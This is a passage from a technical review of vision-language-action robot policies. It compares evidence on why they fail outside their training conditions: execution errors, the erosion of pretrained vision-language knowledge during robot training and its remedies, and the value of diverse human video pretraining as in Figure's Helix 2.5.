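| Distracting objects | 84.7 | 61.8 | 25.2 |
| Common sense and distracting objects | 55.0 | 26.9 | 14.7 |

The gap exists even in the original scenes, where the policy approached the right object every time but failed in almost a third of attempts. That part of the gap reflects a lack of skill and is not evidence about generalization. Newer models have this problem too. *Act with Intent* (2026) reports success rates of 52.3% for π0.5 and 64.3% for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 on the same four tasks. Adding a training signal about upcoming behaviour raised these to 58.8% and 84.7%.

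Unseen targets widen the gap to 55 points. When both objects are unseen, the gap is 35 points, about as wide as in the original scenes. This is based on the 55.9% success rate in the table above, which is the average across the group's four tasks. Fang and colleagues' summary instead gives a success rate of 75.7%, which would be better than in the original scenes and would narrow the gap to 16 points. That figure looks like a copying error, because it is the group's average grasp rate in their task-by-task results.

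The groups also contain different tasks, some of them harder than others. A fairer comparison keeps the object the same and changes only the target. The carrot and the plate appear in BridgeV2, and the other objects in this table of success rates do not:

| Object to move | Plate | Ramekin | Wheel | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 54% | 64% | 51% | 31% |
| Coke can | 81% | 85% | 58% | 24% |

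In all eight cases, the policy approached the right object in at least 98% of attempts. With 72 attempts, the standard error is up to six points, so small differences in success rate mean little. The large differences don't depend on familiarity. The policy succeeded far more often at putting an unseen can on an unseen ramekin than at putting the familiar carrot on the familiar plate, and the keyboard was a hard target for both objects. Fang and colleagues likewise found that grasping depended more on the object itself than on whether it appeared in the training data. They also found that changing only the target could change grasp rates by up to 40%, even though the robot had to pick up the same object in the same way, which is good evidence that the movements are brittle.

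On average, the share of attempts with a correct approach fell from 100% in the original scenes to 90% across the whole suite, which includes unfamiliar conditions. The share of approaches that led to a grasp fell from 87% to 75%, and the share of grasps that led to success fell from 78% to 73%. The drop was largest for grasping, as the view predicts, but it was almost as large for the approach.

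The intention measure probably understates the problem with the approach, because it is lenient. A gripper that passes within 5 cm of the carrot on its way elsewhere counts as having approached it, and the plain scenes contain almost nothing else to approach. When the team put an orange beside the carton in an orange juice task, all the models often went for the wrong object. The measure also ignores the destination. In the can-and-keyboard task, the policy grasped the can in 83% of attempts but completed the task in only 24%. It either failed to recognize the keyboard as the place to put the can or put the can down badly, and the intention score is 100% in both cases.

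### Failures on other robots

Tests on physical robots have found the same pattern in some policies. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, gave a two-armed robot four tasks: wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. With the objects in new positions, two of the pretrained policies, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time but completed the task in under 7% of trials. The gripper often missed the object by less than a centimetre. However, they succeeded only about 13% of the time with the objects in their training positions.

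π0 did much better in the same trials. It succeeded 72.3% of the time under training conditions, 66.8% with the objects moved and 58.5% with unseen objects in new positions. ACT, a small policy trained from scratch on each task, fell from 48.3% to 5.5%. The dish task gives the best comparison, because the two policies started level:

| Policy | Training conditions | Objects moved | Unseen objects, moved |
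|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| ACT | 86% | 36% | 12% |

The robot has to hold the dish in one gripper and wipe it with the other, so choosing the right object is not enough. This result counts against a strict version of the view, because π0's execution carried over too, but it doesn't show that web data were the reason. π0 had also trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots.

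The kind of failure also depends on the kind of shift. *VG-Steer* (2026), which tests a method for correcting a policy's movements while it runs, labels each physical trial by the first event that ended it. When the objects were in new positions, all 31 failures of the uncorrected policy were missed grasps. When the task changed, 11 of its 16 failures were grasps of the wrong object. With the correction, missed grasps fell to 13 and wrong-object grasps to one, and in most of the remaining failures the robot dropped the object while carrying it.

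Simply moving the target object can stop a policy from getting near it. *LIBERO-PRO*, an altered version of LIBERO, includes tasks with the target in a new place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), π0.5 reached the moved target in only 22.0% of these trials and succeeded in 16.6%, or about three quarters of the trials in which it reached the target. The paper attributes the misses to a tendency to go where the object was in training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes almost the reverse of the INT-ACT pattern, in which a policy chooses the wrong object and then follows it accurately when the experimenters move it.

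Stricter measurements show failures at several stages of a task. *Bridging the Morphology Gap* (2026) adapts π0.5 from simple grippers to a many-fingered hand and measures each stage over 400 attempts. The ordinary fine-tuned policy reached the object in 76.0% of attempts, grasped it in 73.7% of the attempts in which it reached it, and completed the task in 89.7% of those in which it grasped it. Reaching and grasping therefore failed at similar rates. Training that gave the arm and hand a shared signal for the stage of the grasp raised the three success rates to 92.8%, 95.1% and 97.2%.

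*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) classifies a physical robot arm's failures by hand. After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot chose the wrong object 17 times, ignored the scene and repeated a training trajectory 15 times, failed to grasp the object 15 times, and grasped the object but mishandled its release 12 times. A training method that protects the backbone's pretrained features cut wrong choices to one and failed grasps to eight, while release errors rose to 13. Most of the remaining failures were execution errors, but the drop in failed grasps suggests that better recognition can also improve movement.

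Grasping looks like the main obstacle in long household tasks. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts labelled the cause of each error from videos, and failed grasps were the most common cause. Most failed grasps happened where the robot had no clear way to grip the object and needed to move it first. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports that, on a low-cost arm, unstable grasps and endlessly repeated motions persisted in all the VLAs, including those that kept better track of the scene's state.

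### Learning a new task from one demonstration

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman et al., 2026) examines the same split in a policy that learns a new task. π0.5 failed completely on ten long LIBERO tasks, but fine-tuning it on a single demonstration of each raised average success to 33.5%. The fine-tuned policy often approached the right objects in the right order, but its contact, alignment and grasping were unreliable.

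The team then froze the whole policy and trained a small network on top of it by reinforcement learning. This network receives the backbone's features and π0.5's proposed action, and outputs the action the robot executes. Its only reward signal is whether the task is finished. After practice in simulation, average success reached 91.2%. On a physical two-armed robot, about six hours of practice raised the average over two tasks from 33.5% to 73.5%, with 15 trials per task.

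Next the team changed the simulated scenes without further training. The familiar score in each row is for the same tasks as the changed one:

| Change | Tasks | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased instruction | 10 | 91.2% | 90.2% |
| New colours, textures or sizes | 5 | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Target moved by up to 5 cm | 3 | 85.8% | 63.6% |
| Target moved by up to 10 cm | 3 | 85.8% | 35.6% |
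| Target moved by up to 20 cm | 3 | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| New shape, same kind of object | 4 | 92.5% | 29.0% |
| Two objects exchange places | 5 | 88.7% | 0% |
| Different kind of object | 1 | 98.7% | 2.0% |

The policy lost most of its performance when the required movement changed, but not when it stayed the same. Among the four tasks with new shapes, success fell only from 98.7% to 90.7% with a bowl that the robot could grip in the same way. It fell below 3% on two soup can tasks that needed a different grip.

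Kowshik and colleagues credit the frozen backbone for the policy's robustness to changes in wording and appearance. This is plausible, because the small network adds little ability to process images or language. But the backbone was frozen only during reinforcement learning. In the earlier fine-tuning, the team fully retrained the vision encoder and adjusted the language layers through small added matrices. They also did not test a policy without pretraining under the same shifts, so the experiment does not measure how much of the robustness came from web data.

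The zero success rate for exchanged objects is also hard to classify as a failure of execution, because both objects and the ways to grip them were familiar. Kowshik and colleagues attribute the result to the new directions of approach and the new order of grasps. But a policy that returned to an object's old location would also score zero, and the success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

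### Why movement is harder to carry over

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that collections of images and text lack the robot's states, its commands, the forces involved and their timing. Captions also often leave out exact distances. Cameras on the robot cannot make up for all of this, since they do not directly sense contact force, friction or how far a surface gives way (*TaF-VLA*, 2026). Robot datasets don't help much either, since they usually label a recording with something like "pick up the cup" and leave out how firmly to hold it.

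Recognition and movement also need different information from an image. Two photographs of a mug should get the same caption even if the mug is a centimetre further left in one of them, so a VLM's training does little to make it preserve that difference, but a robot needs it to place its gripper. This also accounts for part of the INT-ACT gap, because the two measures tolerate different errors. The intention measure counts an approach as correct if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the object, while Zhang and colleagues saw grasps fail by less than 1 cm. A policy with a typical error of 2 cm would score almost perfectly on intention and fail most of its grasps, even in a familiar scene. After a miss, compounding error makes recovery less likely.

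The remaining reason is that π0's action expert, unlike its backbone, learns only from robot data, which is mostly from toy kitchens in the BridgeV2-only version. The backbone can recognize a keyboard from its web training, but the expert may never have had to place anything on one. For one critical moment in a failed trial, Kowshik and colleagues sampled 33 actions from the fine-tuned policy. The action that eventually worked lay far outside that cluster, so choosing more carefully among the policy's sampled actions would not have found it.

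Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on this division in *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do*. They argue that a robot needs language only for what to do, and can learn how to move from practice without instructions. They had a robot move at random among objects for 30 hours and trained a model to infer which action had led from one camera image to the next. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200 labelled demonstrations. With the camera in a different position, it succeeded only 25% of the time, but policies pretrained on far more labelled robot data fell to zero.

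If narrow action data are the cause, a wider range of practice should help the policy handle more situations without any change to the backbone, and Kowshik and colleagues found that it can. They had the robot keep practising in simulation, without new demonstrations, as they moved the objects progressively further from their original places. With a pair of coffee pots displaced by up to 10 cm, this practice raised success from 22.7% to 75.3%, about the same as for a policy trained on 50 demonstrations. On a task with two cans, it raised success only from 14.0% to 28.7%.

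## The view that robot training erodes what pretraining gave

The argument about execution assumes that a policy can still recognize a keyboard after robot training, which some researchers doubt. They think a VLA loses much of the broad web knowledge of the VLM it was built from as it learns to output movements. If they are right, a better training procedure could prevent some failures on unfamiliar objects and instructions without any new robot data.

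### How the action loss reaches the backbone

Training adjusts each parameter of a network in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was. This direction is the gradient, and the training software computes it backwards, from the output towards the input. In a VLA with an action expert, erosion would happen as follows:

1. The backbone turns the images and the instruction into features, and the expert predicts a movement from them.
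2. The software compares this with the demonstrated movement and computes gradients, first for the expert's parameters and then, through the features, for the backbone's.
3. The expert starts from random values, so its early gradients push the backbone towards features that suit a network that has not yet learned anything.
4. The demonstrations cover few objects, rooms and phrasings. Telling a yield sign from a stop sign does nothing to reduce the error on "pick up the spoon", so the action loss gives the network no reason to keep that ability.
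5. The parameters that separate the two signs also take part in other computations. Updates that improve the spoon movement change them, and the unused distinction fades.

Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The random expert and the narrow data are separate causes, and they call for different remedies.

Driess and colleagues emphasize the role of the randomly initialized expert. They found that π0 followed instructions less well than a variant that generates continuous movements inside the backbone, where only small input and output layers start from random values. Pretraining the expert before attaching it, as the Qwen Team did, is another way to avoid the problem. But forgetting also seems to occur without an expert. Much of the evidence for erosion comes from OpenVLA, an open policy with 7 billion parameters that, like RT-2, outputs actions as tokens.

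### Before and after robot training

The simplest check is to give a VLM the same test before and after robot training. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this in *TwinBrainVLA* with two of Alibaba's Qwen VLMs, using POPE, a set of questions about whether an object appears in a picture. One of them, Qwen3-VL, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. The scores also collapsed when the team mixed an equal amount of ordinary question-answering data into the robot training data.

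The final figure is too low to measure the model's knowledge of objects. POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had forgotten everything about objects but still answered would get about half of them right. The trained model had probably stopped producing usable answers, which is unsurprising because its training never required it to produce text.

In *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues also looked for damage inside the network, comparing OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was built from. They asked both models whether a photograph contained a cup, a bottle or a knife, and plotted the features for the object's name in two dimensions. Prismatic's features formed a separate cluster for each object, while OpenVLA's overlapped. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image the models attended to. OpenVLA's maps were diffuse and often centred on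 the wrong thing, but the sharp maps used for comparison came from Qwen2.5-VL, a different VLM, so some of the difference may not come from robot training.

In their main test, VL-Think, a simulated arm repeats one easy movement. The robot has to put a carrot on the board showing the named colour, sign or symbol, and the carrot is placed so that the grasp always succeeds. Prismatic received the opening image and had to detect whether the board was present and locate it. The last column shows results for a version of OpenVLA that the team trained with its own remedy, which aligns the model's features with those of another vision model.

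| What the boards show | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Public-information signs | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% | 29% |

As the narrow-data explanation predicts, the losses are largest for signs and icons, which robot recordings hardly contain, and absent for colour, which the robot often needs. However, Prismatic answered in words and OpenVLA by moving its arm, so the gap includes both knowledge that OpenVLA lost and knowledge that it kept but could not turn into a movement.

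A linear probe avoids this problem. Researchers freeze a network's features and train a single linear classifier on them to see how much information they still hold. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, a probe on the released OpenVLA model reached 79.9%, and 77.5% after further fine-tuning on robot tasks. Kachaev and colleagues call this a substantial reduction, but 2.4 points is small next to the collapse in question answering. Most of the information about everyday objects evidently survived the fine-tuning, though the probe doesn't show what the original robot training had already removed.

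### Answering questions with the arm

Act2Answer is a larger test on the same principle. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) turned questions from existing VLM benchmarks into 1,720 choices between two pictures. The robot answers by putting a cube on one of them. Each question appears twice, with the pictures swapped, so a policy that always picks the same side scores 50%. They tested seven VLAs this way and gave nine VLMs the same questions to answer in text.

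Averaged over the twelve categories, Prismatic scored 78% and OpenVLA 53%. OpenVLA was right 89% of the time on colours and 64% on shapes, and was close to chance on everything else. Accuracy fell from 99% with Prismatic to 50% with OpenVLA on celebrities, and from 96% to 49% on telling the time. No VLA reliably beat chance at counting or at recognizing symmetry. After further fine-tuning on a small set of pick-and-place recordings, OpenVLA's average fell to 47%.

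π0 also stayed near chance in everything but colour, but the comparison with its source doesn't work. PaliGemma, the VLM inside it, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, colour included, where π0 scored 86%. PaliGemma can surely tell red from blue, and the emoji study below found that it recognizes nine emojis in ten. The text questions probably didn't suit it, and there is no way to tell from these scores how much π0 lost.

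Kachaev and colleagues also trained a probe on every layer of six VLAs to predict the right answer. The middle layers of the backbone often encoded the answer, but the signal weakened towards the layers that produce the action. In π0, the best probe reached 65% accuracy on the backbone and 55% on the action expert, so only about a third of the signal above chance carried over. In Magma, which Microsoft researchers trained on robot and vision-language data together, 87% carried over. Some apparent forgetting is therefore a failure to pass knowledge that is still in the network to the action layers.

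Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for this in *RoboSemanticBench*. They gave a simulated two-armed robot multiple-choice questions in arithmetic, word problems and general knowledge, with four or ten lettered blocks as the answers. They fine-tuned nine VLAs on demonstrations and tested them on new questions. Random guessing would score 17.5% on average across the six suites.

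| Policy | Grasped any answer block | Succeeded with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7% | 21.8% |
| π0 | 98.4% | 12.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1% | 12.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3% | 11.1% |
| QwenGR00T | 95.1% | 10.7% |

These are wrong-task failures, the opposite of the pattern in INT-ACT, where policies usually approached the right object in scenes with few other objects. Replacing the blocks with toy cars, playing cards and shoes made almost no difference to π0.5 and GR00T.

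The team then trained a version of QwenGR00T to write out its reasoning and name the right block before moving. Average success rose from 10.7% to 16.0%. On the arithmetic questions, the robot often grasped a block but still failed, and in 90% of those cases its written reasoning had reached the correct answer, so the knowledge was available but the robot did not act on it. RoboSemanticBench is weaker evidence that robot training removes knowledge, because Yu and colleagues did not test each backbone on the questions before fine-tuning. They rely on the published scores of one Qwen language model, and PaliGemma, another of the backbones, may never have been good at word problems.

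The emoji task in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of robot training. The robot has to put a cube on the correct one of three cards printed with emojis. Emojis are common on the web, but fewer than 5% of the concepts they stand for appear in the task descriptions of the robot data the team used. The team attached an action expert to PaliGemma, as in π0, trained the whole model on 913,000 recordings from many robots, and fine-tuned it on 500 recordings of the task. They then tested it on emojis absent from the fine-tuning data. The execution rate measures how often the robot puts the cube on any card, and the recognition rate measures how often it picks the right one. The overall success rate is the product of the two.

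The model moved well but recognized emojis poorly. Fine-tuning PaliGemma directly, without the broad robot training, raised recognition above 90%. This fine-tuning trained small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged. Something in the broad robot training had therefore made the model's knowledge of emojis less usable. Without that training, though, the robot needed 20,000 training steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement instead of 2,000 to 5,000.

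On a physical arm that only had to touch the right card, the results over 30 trials were:

| Training method | Touched any card | Touched the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Broad robot training, then fine-tuning | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Fine-tuning directly from the VLM | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Robot training plus questions about emojis | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Robot training with actions as tokens | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
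| Robot training with latent actions | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

With three cards, guessing gives 10 out of 30, so the standard recipe left the robot with almost no usable knowledge of emojis. (Latent actions are learned codes that summarize the motion between camera images, and the model predicts them alongside the robot's real actions.)

But Zhang and colleagues also found that robot training taught the model to attend to the gripper, the cube and the cards, which PaliGemma on its own did only loosely. Models trained on more varied robot data also did better than those trained on BridgeV2 alone.

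### Knowledge insulation

If the expert's gradients do the damage, the obvious remedy is to block them. Freezing the backbone would do this, but Driess and colleagues scored 0% with a frozen backbone on a drawer task and on folding shirts, because a VLM's features lack information that a robot needs. Their method, knowledge insulation, blocks the expert's gradients and gives the backbone another way to learn about movement:

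1. The FAST tokenizer turns each demonstrated chunk of actions into tokens, and the backbone learns to predict them as it would predict words.
2. In the same training step, the expert reads the backbone's features and learns to generate the continuous version of the chunk by flow matching.
3. When the software computes the expert's gradient, it treats the backbone's features as constants. The expert's errors then change only the expert.
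4. A mask stops the action tokens and the continuous actions from attending to each other.
5. The training data also include captions, questions about images, object locations and descriptions of a robot's next step.
6. In operation, the expert alone generates the movement.

The total loss is

token loss + α × flow-matching loss

Step 3 makes the two terms act on separate parameters, so the team can set α to 1. Without it, both terms would affect the backbone, and α would set the balance between them.

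The clearest gain from insulation is in training speed. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about as well, while insulation adds only about 20% to the computation. In kitchens absent from the training data, the insulated model was best at putting named items into a drawer, and it followed instructions better than π0 and a version that didn't block gradients. On tabletop tasks with the DROID robot, it scored 0.55, against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for a policy that outputs only tokens. Each score has a margin of 0.09, so these differences could be due to chance.

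Blocking the gradients explains only part of the gains. On the table-clearing task, the version without the block also followed instructions well, as long as its training included web data. For objects the robot had never seen, the web data mattered most. Driess and colleagues add that the insulated model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because certain scenes and tasks always occur together in the recordings.

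Other groups have had less success with parts of the recipe. Training on action tokens did not improve emoji recognition, though that experiment used simple bins, which Driess and colleagues also found to be weaker than FAST. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues rebuilt insulation with web data on a policy whose backbone has only 0.5 billion parameters. It averaged 48.5% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 61.0% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same policy. The model and dataset were much smaller than the ones Driess and colleagues used, so the result is weak evidence about insulation at full scale, but it does show that the recipe can lower performance in a small project.

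### Questions and answers alongside the robot data

Including web data in robot training gave RT-2 a modest gain and helped π0.5 choose unfamiliar objects. The newer results conflict. In Act2Answer, the three VLAs trained this way did better on average than three that were not, mostly because Magma scored 72%. InternVLA-M1 averaged 56%, the same as SpatialVLA, which trained almost entirely on robot data. In RoboSemanticBench, adding question answering lowered QwenGR00T's success rate from 10.7% to 8.2%, and success fell in all six suites.

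The emoji task suggests a reason. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to describe plain images of emojis, and recognition did not improve. It improved when they trained the model on questions about printed emojis lying on the robot's own table. So the questions that helped closely resembled the test, and developers of a household robot could not write such questions for everything it might encounter.

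The format of the model's actions also matters. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, point out that OpenVLA assigns its actions to rarely used tokens and so discards whatever those tokens meant. They instead wrote each number as digits, so that a shift of 0.0312 becomes a string of ordinary characters. On four simulated tasks under familiar conditions, adding vision-language data raised OpenVLA's success rate from 35% to 51% with the usual tokens and from 50% to 78% with digits. When actions and text answers share a format, the robot may be able to reuse more of what the model learned from the answers.

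### Holding the backbone to a frozen copy

Dalal and colleagues take a more direct approach, called Anchor-Align. They keep a frozen copy of the original VLM and run it on the same images and instructions as the VLA in training. At every layer, they measure the squared difference between the two models' features and add the average to the loss:

total loss = action loss + λ₁ × anchoring loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

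The backbone can still adapt to the robot, but training penalizes it for drifting from the original. The alignment term links words to movements. For each demonstrated chunk, a program averages the gripper's motion, skips the chunk if the gripper hardly moved, and otherwise finds the dominant direction. The backbone then has to predict the matching word (up, down, left, right, forward or backward) from the same image used to predict the action. This needs no extra data or human labels.

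| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Alignment only | 65.9% | 88.6% |
| Anchoring only | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Both | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Both, with the direction words shuffled | 61.4% | 84.9% |

LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions and swaps or moves objects, while LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as lighting, camera angle and sensor noise. The last row is a control in which the labels were switched, with "forward" labelled "right" and so on. The model had the same classification to learn and the same anchoring, but the whole gain disappeared, so the meaning of the words evidently matters.

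In physical trials with 20 attempts each, a robot given ordinary fine-tuning on "pick up the green mug" still took the green mug 90% of the time when told to pick up the pink one. With Anchor-Align it took the pink mug every time, but put it on the plate in only 40% of trials because the plate was in a new position. When the object to be picked up varied in a cluttered scene, Anchor-Align raised success from 40% to 85% on one policy and from 45% to 70% on another.

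Kachaev and colleagues use a different teacher, C-RADIOv3, a vision model outside OpenVLA. Their method trains OpenVLA's middle layers to produce features closer to the teacher's. In simulation, average success rose from 53% to 61% with new objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% with changed textures and backgrounds, and from 33% to 39% with changed positions. It fell slightly when the object moved during an attempt.

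### Keeping two copies

Other designs keep a frozen copy of pretrained weights in the finished policy. Grover and colleagues give the policy two vision encoders, one frozen and one trainable, and combine their outputs. They also write actions as digit strings and add vision-language data to the training. Together, these changes raised OpenVLA's success rate from 52% to 77% in scenes with new lighting, textures, distracting objects and camera positions, and π0's from 53% to 60%. On a physical arm, average success over twelve tasks rose from 11% to 25% for OpenVLA and from 9% to 30% for π0. The changes also slow the policies, with π0 taking 1.70 seconds to compute an action instead of 0.73.

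Yu and colleagues keep a complete frozen copy of the VLM alongside the trainable one. The trainable copy can use the frozen copy's features at every layer, but no gradient flows back to the frozen copy. On SimplerEnv's four WidowX tasks, success rose from 52.5% to 58.4% with one Qwen backbone and from 55.2% to about 64.5% with another. These gains are modest for a method that doubles the backbone, but putting a carrot on a plate requires little of the knowledge that the frozen copy preserves.

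Fine-tuning can also erase movements that a policy learned from earlier robot data. *PriorVLA* (2026) describes a policy that keeps its pretrained action expert beside a trainable one and updates a quarter as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Its gains are largest in unfamiliar conditions and with few demonstrations. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), the policy first performs tasks it already knows, then trains on recordings of them mixed with the new demonstrations. When the robot's body had also changed, this raised success on the old tasks from 21.4% to 36.0%, so most of the loss remained.

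### Whether retained knowledge improves control

A robot doesn't need to recognize celebrities to load a dishwasher, and a sceptic can reply that question-answering scores measure something that control doesn't use. Some of the evidence supports this. VLM4VLA, a comparison of backbones, found that better question answering in a VLM does not necessarily make a better policy. Dalal and colleagues also tracked accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in pictures, while the policy trained on robot data:

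| Backbone during robot training | GQA accuracy kept | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | All | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 6% | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Anchor-Align | About 65% | 71.9% | 90.3% |

The frozen backbone kept all its pretrained knowledge but controlled the robot worst, even in unfamiliar conditions. A policy that had lost nearly all its accuracy on GQA did much better, so keeping knowledge helps only if the backbone can also adapt.

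The remedies raise success outside the training conditions as well as quiz scores, but much of the gain also appears in familiar conditions. With the frozen encoder, digit strings and extra data, π0 went from 63% to 69% in familiar scenes and from 53% to 60% in altered ones. The odds of success fall by about a third between the two settings with or without the remedies, so the policy improved in general, with no sign of effective robustness. The improved policy did hold up better when the instruction for picking up a can was reworded. Both versions succeeded about 84% of the time with the original wording, but with the new wording the ordinary π0 fell to 42% and the improved one to 55%.

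Anchor-Align's gains are more likely to reflect real robustness, because most policies already score close to the maximum on the original LIBERO tasks, but they are uneven. When the objects exchanged places, Anchor-Align succeeded 22.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. That rate is still low, though it was the best of any method the team tested. The remedies are good at stopping a robot from going to the wrong mug but help less with the movement that follows.

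It is also unclear whether the gains come from preserving what pretraining gave. Aligning OpenVLA with C-RADIOv3 improved its success in unfamiliar scenes and made its features better for classifying photographs than before fine-tuning (82.1% against 79.9%). But in VL-Think, the alignment recovered little of the lost knowledge of signs and icons. The policy seems to have gained better visual features from C-RADIOv3, which is not what the erosion argument predicts.

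*Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) proposes a metric for judging which features are worth copying. It measures whether situations that are close together in a teacher's feature space lead to similar expert actions in the same task. Alignment helped only with teachers whose features had this structure, and the proposed method stops aligning early, based on the policy's own score. By this measure, a model that can name every traffic sign may still be a poor teacher for a robot if it represents two scenes as similar when they need different movements.

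## The view that diverse physical experience matters more than web pretraining

Some researchers think web pictures and captions were mostly a stopgap, used because robotics had no large dataset of physical activity. In their view, whether a robot can handle a new kitchen depends much more on whether its training covered many kitchens, objects and ways of doing a chore than on whether its network began as a VLM. The data can come from robots or from people who wear cameras while they work. Researchers who try to protect a VLA's backbone from erosion assume instead that the knowledge in it is worth protecting.

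Some results on π0.5 and π0.7 had already given this view some support. π0.5 got much worse at choosing unseen objects when trained without the fixed-arm recordings from many homes, and π0.7 got worse at short new tasks when trained without its most diverse recordings. But those versions still had a backbone trained on the web, so they couldn't show what varied experience does without web pretraining. In September 2026, Figure published results for a policy that did not start from a VLM.

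### A dataset of people at work

The policy, Helix 2.5, learned first from Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday work. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves cooking, stocking shelves or changing oil. At the time of the announcement, the app had 264,000 downloads across 108 countries and about 44,000 weekly users, and it was processing 30 minutes of video per second, or nearly five years of video a day.

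Per 1,000 hours, Index contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments. It stands out for its much larger size rather than its density of environments, since π0.5's 400 hours of mobile-robot data came from about 100 homes. To keep Index varied as it grows, Figure discards clips that closely resemble those already accepted and sets quotas for each task. Figure also generates text captions for every recording, so a policy trained on Index alone still has some language to learn from.

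In an earlier announcement, *Project Go-Big*, Figure said that its robots could navigate cluttered rooms after training only on first-person human video. Navigation mainly requires a robot to choose where to go, while household chores also require it to use its hands, often on cloth that changes shape as the robot pulls it.

### What was new to the robot

Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the robots worked in 30 rented homes "without any new training". The company calls this "zero-shot", which here has a narrow meaning. Training went as follows:

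1. Figure started a network from random weights and pretrained it on Index alone. The previous version, Helix 02, had started from a VLM.
2. It fine-tuned copies of this base on data for three chores: putting toys in a basket, folding towels and making a bed. It collected these data outside the 30 homes.
3. It chose one fixed set of weights per chore and used it in every home, without adapting it to the rooms.

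Helix 2.5 is therefore three specialized models with a common origin, and the trials included no chore absent from its training. The homes had new appearances, objects and positions, while the tasks and the robot's body stayed the same. 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's technical post, adds that an AI model and then human reviewers checked that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the chore data. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables and left the towels crumpled at random angles.

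Index contained chores similar to the test tasks. According to 华尔街见闻, none of the test tasks made up more than 1.90% of the dataset, but the dataset is very large. At the upload rate Figure gives, 1.90% of one day's video would be about 800 hours before filtering, twice the amount of mobile-robot data used to train π0.5.

### The results in 30 homes

To find out whether the ability came from Index or from the chore data, Figure trained a second policy with the same architecture, chore data and training settings, but started it from random weights. It then ran 140 blind trials of each policy on each chore. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a safety intervention and within time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

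| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the top, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

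(Figure's text gives 9% for the policy without Index, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.)

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the contrast look larger than it would on single movements. If a trial has 14 toys, each with the same independent chance of success, a robot that clears the whole room 40% of the time succeeds with about 94% of toys, and one that clears it 5% of the time succeeds with about 81%. For towels, the same calculation gives 89% and 54%. Pretraining still removed about two thirds of the failures per toy and three quarters per towel, which is a large effect. The 56% figure is less certain than it would be from 420 independent trials, because many of the trials took place in the same rooms.

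The pretrained robot also recovered from some mistakes. When it missed a grasp or stood in a bad position, it stepped back and tried again from elsewhere, sometimes walking round to the other side of the bed. Clean demonstrations contain few recoveries, so Index may have helped because people who film themselves at work also make mistakes and correct them. Figure credits the pretraining for this behaviour but did not test that explanation separately.

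### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment is good evidence that Index improved the policy, but it cannot show that Index is better than web pretraining, because neither policy started from a VLM. A third policy, initialized from a VLM and trained on the same chore data, would have tested that. A fourth, initialized from a VLM trained further on Index, would have shown whether using both kinds of pretraining works better than using either alone.

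The policy without Index is also a weak baseline. RT-2 did badly too when it started from random weights, and much better when it started from a VLM. Web pretraining would probably have improved Figure's policy by some unknown amount. The shared training settings may also have suited the pretrained policy better.

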